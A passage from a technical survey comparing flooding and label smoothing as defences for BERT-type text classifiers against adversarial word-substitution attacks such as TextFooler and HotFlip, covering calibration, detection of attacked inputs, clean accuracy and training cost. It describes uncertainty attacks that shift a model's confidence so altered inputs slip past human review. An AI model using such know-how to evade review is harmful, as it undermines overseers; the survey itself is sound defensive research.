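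Dividing the ordinary models' logits by a fitted temperature worked better on familiar text, with errors between 0.8 and 1.1 points. A developer who wants only calibration therefore does not need smoothing. The same correction made the smoothed models worse on all three familiar datasets. A single temperature should normally be able to reduce uniform underconfidence, so the way it was fitted may be the cause.

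*On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup* (2022) reports the same pattern for the same two models, with higher error on every familiar dataset and lower error on the unfamiliar ones, except for RoBERTa on MNLI. Temperature scaling also helped the smoothed models in the same cases. The results match so closely that the figures may come from the earlier study, so it would be unsafe to count them as a replication.

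### Language models after instruction tuning

Smoothing has a better record with generative language models. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, tends to make these models overconfident. Huang and colleagues (2025) tuned three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on three instruction datasets, with and without smoothing at α = 0.1, and measured calibration on three sets of multiple-choice questions.

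Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in all 27 comparisons, while accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point. One comparison repeats another's figures exactly, probably because of a copying error. ECE fell most for Gemma2-2B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 35.3 points to 1.6. For Llama3-8B tuned on the same data, it fell from 3.8 to 1.6.

Label smoothing improved calibration much less for Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the size of the vector from which a model computes its logits. A shorter vector limits how far apart the logits can be, and a large vocabulary leaves many other tokens to share the remaining probability. Such a model cannot become very overconfident, so smoothing has little to correct. Gemma2-2B is also small, but they argue that the way its design caps the logits makes overconfidence possible again.

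*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to two benchmarks covering 29 and 42 languages. Instruction tuning raised confidence even in languages absent from the tuning data, often without improving accuracy. In Yoruba, for example, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same. Smoothing lowered the average ECE in all 12 comparisons, but by very different amounts. One Gemma2-2B model's ECE fell from 31.7 points to 4.4 on the 42-language benchmark, while a Llama-3.1-8B model's fell only from 15.9 to 15.3 on the other.

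These results are consistent with the ones for BERT. The generative models were overconfident before smoothing, and the test questions differed from the tuning data, much as in Desai and Durrett's unfamiliar datasets. Smoothing also acted on the choice of each next token rather than on a handful of class labels. Neither study attacked its models, so the improvement in calibration does not show whether they resist altered text.

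### What flooding implies for calibration

Flooding at the levels used for BERT should reduce confidence far less than smoothing at α = 0.45. The ordinary average of the true-class probabilities cannot be lower than their geometric mean, which is $e^{-b}$ at a training loss of $b$, and the model's confidence cannot be lower than the probability it gives the true class. Average confidence on the training texts is therefore at least $e^{-b}$:

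| Flood level | Lowest average confidence on training texts |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95.1% |
| 0.1 | 90.5% |
| 0.2 | 81.9% |

BERT's accuracy on SST-2 is about 92%, so a flood level of 0.05 to 0.1 allows good calibration on average. But the bound applies only to the average over the training texts, so a flooded model could still be overconfident on some texts and underconfident on others.

Zhu and Rao found a lower test loss with flooding, but this does not establish that predictions on attacked inputs are better calibrated, because the loss reflects changes in both confidence and accuracy.

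### Low calibration error and shortcuts

A classifier can be well calibrated and still depend on a few words that an attacker can replace. In *The Reliability Paradox* (2025), Bihani and Rayz looked for such dependence in BERT, RoBERTa and three similar models. They compared the three words that most influenced each prediction with the words most strongly associated with the predicted label in the dataset. They counted a prediction as relying on a shortcut when its influential words were among those associated with the label.

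On AG News, all five models had a near-perfect ECE of 0.01, but 92 to 97% of their predictions relied on shortcuts by this definition. Shortcuts can lead to errors, as when a model classified a story about relations between the United States and "oil-rich Venezuela" as business instead of world news.

The definition is broad enough to count "awesome" as a shortcut to a positive label, although a person would also use that word to judge a review. TextFooler finds and replaces words of this kind. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary BERT kept only 11.1% accuracy on AG News under that attack. The models came from different training runs, but together the results suggest that good calibration on news stories offers little protection.

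Bihani and Rayz go further and argue that better-calibrated models rely more on shortcuts. Their evidence is weaker here, because the calibration errors for two-class tasks look wrong. They report an ECE of 0.44 for BERT on SST-2, where its F1 score, a measure similar to accuracy here, was about 0.92. Both figures can be right only if BERT's average confidence in its correct answers was at most about 61%. More likely, the calculation used the probability of "positive" as the confidence for both classes, so a confident and correct "negative" prediction would be counted as having almost no confidence. The AG News result does not have this problem.

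### Easily attacked inputs are often badly calibrated

In 2021, Qin, Wang and colleagues found a more direct connection between calibration and attacks, though only for images (*Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*). For each test image, they searched for the smallest change that would alter the classifier's prediction. They then sorted the images into ten equal groups by the size of that change and measured calibration on the original images.

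On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the easily attacked groups had lower accuracy and larger calibration errors, because confidence did not fall as much as accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) was close to zero for the most robust images. The trend was generally the same on ImageNet, except that the most easily attacked group was fairly well calibrated.

Ordinary label smoothing gives all these images the same target. Qin and colleagues instead gave each group of training images its own target and adjusted it after every epoch. If $q_r$ is the true-class target for group $r$, the update is

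$$q_r \leftarrow q_r - \eta\,(\text{conf}_r - \text{acc}_r),$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size, and the confidence and accuracy come from validation images of similar robustness. Suppose a group's target is 0.95, its validation confidence is 0.92 and its accuracy is 0.84. With $\eta = 0.1$, the next target is 0.942. Groups on which the model is overconfident thus receive more smoothing. The ECE, in percentage points, was:

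| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 with added noise, blur and similar changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 2.5 | 6.1 | 16.7 |
| Label smoothing | 1.1 | 2.8 | 10.1 |
| Smoothing by robustness | 0.6 | 2.3 | 6.4 |

Plain smoothing helped here, unlike in Desai and Durrett's tests on familiar text. One reason may be that Qin and colleagues chose the smoothing strength that worked best on validation data, while Desai and Durrett kept it fixed. A strength chosen for robustness, such as α = 0.45, may be far from the best one for calibration.

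The method sets the confidence for an image according to how vulnerable the image is, but this does not show that correcting the confidence makes the image harder to attack. For text, Zheng and colleagues obtained their large gains in accuracy under attack by doing roughly the opposite. They applied smoothing to the most robust training texts and used ordinary labels for the rest. A rule that improves calibration may therefore work poorly as a defence.

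### Whether confidence reveals attacks and errors

Some systems send texts to a person when the model's confidence is low. For this purpose, the ranking of texts by confidence matters more than calibration. The usual measure is the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen clean text has higher confidence than a randomly chosen attacked one. A score of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect.

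Chen, Wang and Ji (2023) tested this in *Making Pre-trained Language Models both Task-solvers and Self-calibrators*, using toxic and harmless comments and T5, a language model that answers in text. They used five attacks, including HotFlip, which is a white-box attack, and ROCKET, an earlier attack by Chen and others. For each attack, they collected 1,000 altered comments that had fooled a trained T5 model.

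| AUROC for detecting attacked comments | Ordinary training | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 74.9 | 71.1 |
| TextBugger | 79.1 | 74.5 |
| BERT-Attack | 81.1 | 76.5 |
| HotFlip | 83.5 | 78.7 |
| ROCKET | 77.2 | 64.2 |

Smoothing made detection worse under every attack. It must have changed which comments received relatively high confidence, because a lower ceiling on confidence cannot explain the result. Temperature scaling also changes the scale of the logits, and it left all five scores unchanged.

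The result comes from one task, and the attacker did not adapt the comments to the smoothed model. Some comments may no longer have fooled that model, in which case its high confidence on them was justified. The result is still direct evidence against the idea that softer predictions make attacks easier to notice.

Smoothing also tended to make ordinary errors harder to catch. It lowered the AUROC for separating correct from wrong predictions on eight of nine datasets covering sentiment, hate speech and sentence inference. The changes were mostly small, such as from 85.8 to 81.9 on Amazon reviews and from 82.1 to 80.5 on MNLI. On the ninth dataset, a set of toxic comments, the AUROC rose from 90.3 to 91.2. On SST-5, a set of film reviews the model had not trained on, the model could answer 21% of the texts at 95% accuracy with ordinary training but only 3% with smoothing.

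A possible cause is the error amplification that Zhou and colleagues described, in which the smoothing penalty lowers the true class's logit even when the model is wrong. This reduces the model's confidence in a correct prediction, but on an error it lowers the class that the model should have predicted. The penalty may therefore bring the confidence of correct and wrong predictions closer together.

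Chen and colleagues had more success by training T5 to judge whether its own answers were right. Under all five attacks, this raised the AUROC for detecting attacked comments above that of ordinary training, to between 84.6 and 88.0.

### Attacks on the confidence itself

An attacker who knows that a system rejects uncertain texts can keep searching after the label has flipped. Besides SemAttack, Yang and colleagues used a second white-box attack, which already produces confident errors:

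| BERT's average confidence in its errors | Ordinary | Smoothed | Smoothed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 98.8 | 76.4 | 77.5 |
| Yelp | 99.2 | 76.5 | 77.5 |
| AG News | 95.4 | 63.3 | 66.3 |

The smoothed model's confidence in these errors is almost as high as its target for correct answers. A rule that rejected predictions below 70% confidence would let most SST-2 errors through unless their confidence varied widely around the average. On SNLI, by contrast, the model's average confidence in its errors was only 37.3%, barely above the minimum for three classes.

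*On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that directly target a model's uncertainty. Some lower it so that the system accepts an input it should have sent to a human reviewer, while others raise it, which can overwhelm reviewers with harmless inputs. Both kinds can work without changing the predicted class, so accuracy under attack would not reveal them. The paper reports, based on theory and tests on image models, that adversarial training also protects against these attacks.

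The theory shows why low confidence alone does not give the same protection. Suppose that inputs of a certain kind belong to class A with probability $z$, and that an attacker can shift the model's prediction by at most $\beta$. With two classes and unlimited data, ordinary training leads to a prediction of $z$, while adversarial training leads to

$$z - \beta\,(2z - 1),$$

which is closer to 50%. For $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, this is 0.74. Label smoothing has an optimum of the same form:

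$$(1-\alpha)\,z + \frac{\alpha}{2} = z - \frac{\alpha}{2}\,(2z - 1).$$

With α = 0.4, it also gives 0.74. The two models would be equally confident on clean inputs, but only adversarial training penalises the model for how far an attacker can move its prediction.

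## Clean accuracy, training time and the choice of setting

Neither flooding nor label smoothing reduces clean accuracy much; in most published tests it stays within two points of ordinary training. Both methods add little time to each epoch. Choosing the flood level or the smoothing factor is more difficult, because clean accuracy barely changes with either, so it is a poor guide to the best setting under attack.

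### Flooding

The most favourable figures come from Liu and colleagues, who proposed Flooding-X. For BERT, clean accuracy in percent was:

| Dataset | Plain BERT | Adversarial training | Flooding | Flooding-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 95.0 | 95.0 to 97.0 | 95.0 | 97.5 |
| AG News | 94.9 | 94.6 to 95.2 | 94.8 | 94.9 |
| SST-2 | 92.7 | 92.2 to 93.0 | 93.4 | 93.1 |
| QNLI | 90.6 | 90.4 to 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.8 |
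| MRPC | 83.8 | 83.8 to 87.7 | 87.0 | 88.9 |

Plain flooding had lower clean accuracy than Flooding-X on four of the five datasets, which suggests that its $b$ was not chosen to maximise clean accuracy. Choosing $b$ that way could have explained why plain flooding did worse under attack.

Wang and Lin found the opposite effect with BERT. In their benchmark, Flooding-X lowered clean accuracy from 91.5% to 89.8% on SST-2, from 84.4% to 82.7% on MRPC and from 92.8% to 91.6% on SciTail, and left it unchanged on MR. The ordinary BERT models in the two studies scored almost the same on MRPC, but the Flooding-X models differed by six points. One team trained for ten epochs and the other for four, and the flood levels probably differed too.

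Across all four encoders in the benchmark, the average change in clean accuracy, in percentage points, was:

| Defence | SST-2 | MR | MRPC | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| FreeLB | +0.6 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| TAVAT | +1.2 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Flooding-X | −0.2 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| Label smoothing | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | +0.3 | 0.0 | −0.6 | −0.4 |

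Flooding reduced clean accuracy most clearly on SciTail, where all four encoders lost between 0.8 and 1.3 points. On the other three datasets, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BGE-M3 mostly stayed level or gained slightly.

Adding flooding to adversarial training does not seem to harm clean accuracy. On SST-2, Zhu and Rao found gains of 0.3 points with FreeLB, 0.9 with TAVAT and 1.0 with InfoBERT. On AG News, flooding lowered FreeLB's accuracy from 95.2% to 94.7% and raised InfoBERT's from 93.9% to 94.9%. The AG News figure for TAVAT with flooding, 93.58%, is probably a copying error. It is identical to the SST-2 figure, and the paper's text describes TAVAT as the only method that flooding did not improve on AG News.

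### Label smoothing

Yang and colleagues found that label smoothing at α = 0.45 barely changed clean accuracy when they tested a model on the dataset it was trained on. BERT went from 92.0% to 92.1% on SST-2, from 94.8% to 94.7% on AG News, from 89.6% to 89.2% on SNLI and from 84.4% to 83.7% on MR. Adversarial label smoothing lowered accuracy slightly more, by 0.5 points on AG News and 1.1 on SNLI.

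Smoothing sometimes cost more on a less familiar dataset:

| Trained on → tested on | BERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| MR → SST-2 | 90.7 → 91.1 | 88.2 → 89.0 |
| SST-2 → Yelp | 92.5 → 92.4 | 91.7 → 91.1 |
| SNLI → MNLI | 73.4 → 72.1 | 65.4 → 62.1 |

Only the last row suggests a real loss in accuracy. Even without smoothing, both models were much less accurate on MNLI. DistilBERT scored 65.2% on MNLI with α = 0.1, so weaker smoothing may avoid the loss. But BERT scored 71.9% at α = 0.1, slightly below its result with the stronger smoothing.

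### Differences too small to interpret

Most of these changes amount to a handful of texts. The gain on SST-2 from 92.0% to 92.1% is a single text out of 872. If two models with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ make independent mistakes on $n$ test texts, the choice of texts alone will produce differences of up to about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{e_1(1-e_1)+e_2(1-e_2)}{n}}$$

in 95% of comparisons. For some of the larger changes, this gives:

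| Comparison | Change in points | Chance margin |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding-X, IMDB (Liu and colleagues) | +2.5 | ±0.3 |
| Flooding-X, MRPC (Liu and colleagues) | +5.1 | ±2.3 |
| Flooding-X with BERT, SST-2 (Wang and Lin) | −1.7 | ±1.9 |
| Flooding-X with BERT, MRPC (Wang and Lin) | −1.7 | ±2.5 |
| Flooding added to TAVAT, SST-2 (Zhu and Rao) | +0.9 | ±2.4 |
| Smoothing with DistilBERT, SNLI → MNLI (Yang and colleagues) | −3.3 | ±4.2 |

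Two classifiers tested on the same texts tend to make many of the same mistakes, so the true margins of error are narrower, perhaps by a third. The two drops in accuracy with BERT and the drop on MNLI would then be as large as chance could plausibly produce, or slightly larger.

Results also vary between training runs. Bae and colleagues trained image classifiers three times per method and report standard errors of about 0.3 points for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 points between runs, so two single runs of the same method could differ by 1.5 points. BERT may vary more or less, and Xie and colleagues found that flooding makes its predictions less consistent from run to run. Without repeated runs, a change of one or two points in either direction cannot be attributed to the method. The large gains on MRPC and IMDB in the Flooding-X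 paper are probably not chance, but the benchmark did not reproduce the MRPC gain and did not include IMDB.

### Why robustness might cost accuracy

Zhu and Rao write that adversarial training always lowers clean accuracy, and cite a 2019 theoretical analysis of the trade-off. The argument is that adversarial training trains the model to give the same answer everywhere within some distance of each example, so the model can't use any clue that an attacker can reverse within that distance, even one that helps on ordinary text. For example, a reviewer who calls a film's effects "cheap" is usually less pleased than one who calls them "inexpensive", and a model that must treat the two words alike loses that evidence. In Goibert and Dohmatob's toy problem, ignoring the fragile feature lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points.

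Adversarial training has mostly not reduced clean accuracy in BERT-type models. In Zhu and Rao's SST-2 results, all three forms of adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 0.3 to 0.7 points, and in the benchmark FreeLB and TAVAT raised it on average. This is probably because these methods move the word vectors only a short way, which removes few useful clues and discourages overfitting. Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB to discourage overfitting.

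Flooding and label smoothing train on unaltered text, so they don't force the model to ignore anything. With unlimited data, smoothing would only pull the predicted probabilities towards an even split. For any α below 1, the classes would stay in the same order, so the predicted label wouldn't change. Any loss of accuracy must come from limited data or imperfect training.

Flooding can cost accuracy more directly, because a model can meet the flood level by getting some training examples wrong. The true class of a misclassified example has a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. At an average loss of $b$, the share of training examples that the model gets wrong can therefore be as high as $b/0.693$, but no higher:

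| Flood level | Highest possible share of training errors |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 72% |

These are upper limits, and a flooded model may make no training errors. Ishida and colleagues found that the flood level with the best validation accuracy often still allowed perfect training accuracy.

### Sensitivity to the flood level

If $b$ is lower than any batch loss the model reaches, flooding never reverses an update and the result is ordinary training. If $b = 0.693$, a two-class model can reach that loss without learning anything, by giving both classes 50% on every text. Liu and colleagues describe both failures and report that even slight changes to $b$ between these extremes can greatly alter BERT's accuracy under TextFooler attacks.

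The best level for clean accuracy depends on how many labels are wrong. Ishida and colleagues tested this on artificial data, including points arranged in two spirals:

| Labels flipped | Average chosen $b$ | Accuracy without flooding | With flooding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| 5% | 0.12 | 89.9 | 93.9 |
| 10% | 0.24 | 82.4 | 87.6 |

Bae and colleagues saw a similar benefit on SST-2 after deliberately corrupting some of the labels, with the flooding methods clearly beating ordinary training over seven runs. With the original labels on CIFAR-100, plain flooding was slightly less accurate than no flooding (55.9% against 56.6%), even though they had chosen $b$ on validation data. Noisy labels are therefore a reason to use flooding even when attacks are not a concern.

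### Sensitivity to the smoothing factor

Label smoothing is easier to set. As Yang and colleagues raised α, clean accuracy changed little, and robustness levelled off at about 0.45. Some of the figures for BERT were:

| | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, clean accuracy | 92.0 | 92.2 | 92.1 |
| SST-2, TextFooler success rate | 96.4 | 94.4 | 88.9 |
| Yelp, clean accuracy | 97.7 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
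| Yelp, TextFooler success rate | 99.3 | 98.0 | 92.9 |
| SNLI, clean accuracy | 89.6 | 88.9 | 89.2 |
| SNLI, TextFooler success rate | 96.5 | 96.7 | 96.2 |

The plateau may not carry over to other kinds of data. *DeepTrust* (2025), a study of Android malware detection, used a different form of smoothing that mixes the true labels with another model's predictions. It reports that weights of 0.1 and 0.2 on those predictions improved robustness, while high weights reduced it. Accuracy without an attack stayed nearly flat across the range of weights.

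### Choosing a setting for clean accuracy or for robustness

A developer who picked α by clean accuracy would choose 0.1 on SST-2 and Yelp and no smoothing on SNLI, but the differences in clean accuracy are so small that this choice is close to random. Under TextFooler, an α of 0.45 was better on all three datasets, though only marginally on SNLI.

Flooding has the same problem, and it matters more because robustness is more sensitive to $b$. In Zhu and Rao's test of flooding alone, the level with the lowest clean accuracy had the highest accuracy under attack, while one that tied for the best clean accuracy did worst under attack. Choosing $b$ by clean accuracy can also give different values from one trial to the next. In one of Ishida and colleagues' artificial tasks, the chosen $b$ averaged 0.17 over ten trials, with a standard deviation of 0.10.

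A developer could instead run the attack at several settings and keep the best. If they do this on the test set and report the same result, the figure will be too high, because the best score is partly due to luck. Suppose the settings are equally good, and chance gives their measured accuracy under attack a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the best of five will look 3.5 points better than it is, and the best of ten 4.6 points better. This could account for a good part of the smaller gains in the literature, but not for Flooding-X's original gain of 24 points on SST-2.

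It is often unclear how researchers chose their settings. Wang and Lin give no criterion for choosing among their five values of α. They used default settings for the three forms of adversarial training, which may have given smoothing an advantage. Yang and colleagues used α = 0.45 on every dataset, so their results are less likely to reflect a lucky choice of α.

A fairer procedure is to attack a separate validation set at each setting, choose the best setting, and then attack the test set once using that setting. The baselines should get the same number of tries.

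### Training time

Wang and Lin timed the training of RoBERTa relative to ordinary fine-tuning:

| Defence | SST-2 | MRPC | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding-X | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Label smoothing | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| FreeLB | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| TAVAT | 4.2 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| PGD | 6.3 | 10.2 | 4.1 |

These multiples are rough. With five attack steps, PGD needs six passes through the network per update, which is close to the multiple of 6.3 on SST-2 but well below the 10.2 on MRPC. Changing the loss should take almost no extra computation, and Liu and colleagues measured an increase of only 2 to 5% for flooding. Their largest gap was on IMDB, where one epoch took 1,087 seconds with flooding and 19,279 with InfoBERT. They timed plain flooding, so their figures may not include the time to compute the extra gradients that gradient accordance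 requires.

Time per epoch understates flooding's training time if flooding needs the later epochs to work, as Liu and colleagues' results suggest. At the speed they measured on SST-2, ten epochs with flooding take about 45 minutes, roughly 3.5 times as long as three ordinary epochs, which take 13 minutes. Three epochs of FreeLB would take 52 minutes.

Searching for a value of α adds training time. On SST-2, trying five values takes about 5.5 times as long as one ordinary run, more than twice as long as a single FreeLB run and nearly as long as a PGD run. Adversarial training also has settings to tune, but the comparison is as favourable as the published multiples suggest only if a default such as α = 0.45 works without a search.

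Adversarial training now also takes less computation. Yang, Liu and He describe a variant of their one-step method that computes a new perturbation for each text only once every $I$ epochs and reuses it in between. Each update then takes an average of $1 + 1/I$ backward passes, or 1.2 with $I = 5$, about the same as the benchmark's multiple for Flooding-X. They report that this reduces robustness only slightly. However, the variant needs more storage. For the 25,000 training reviews in IMDB, which average 268 words, keeping one perturbation per word for BERT takes about 20 gigabytes in single precision.
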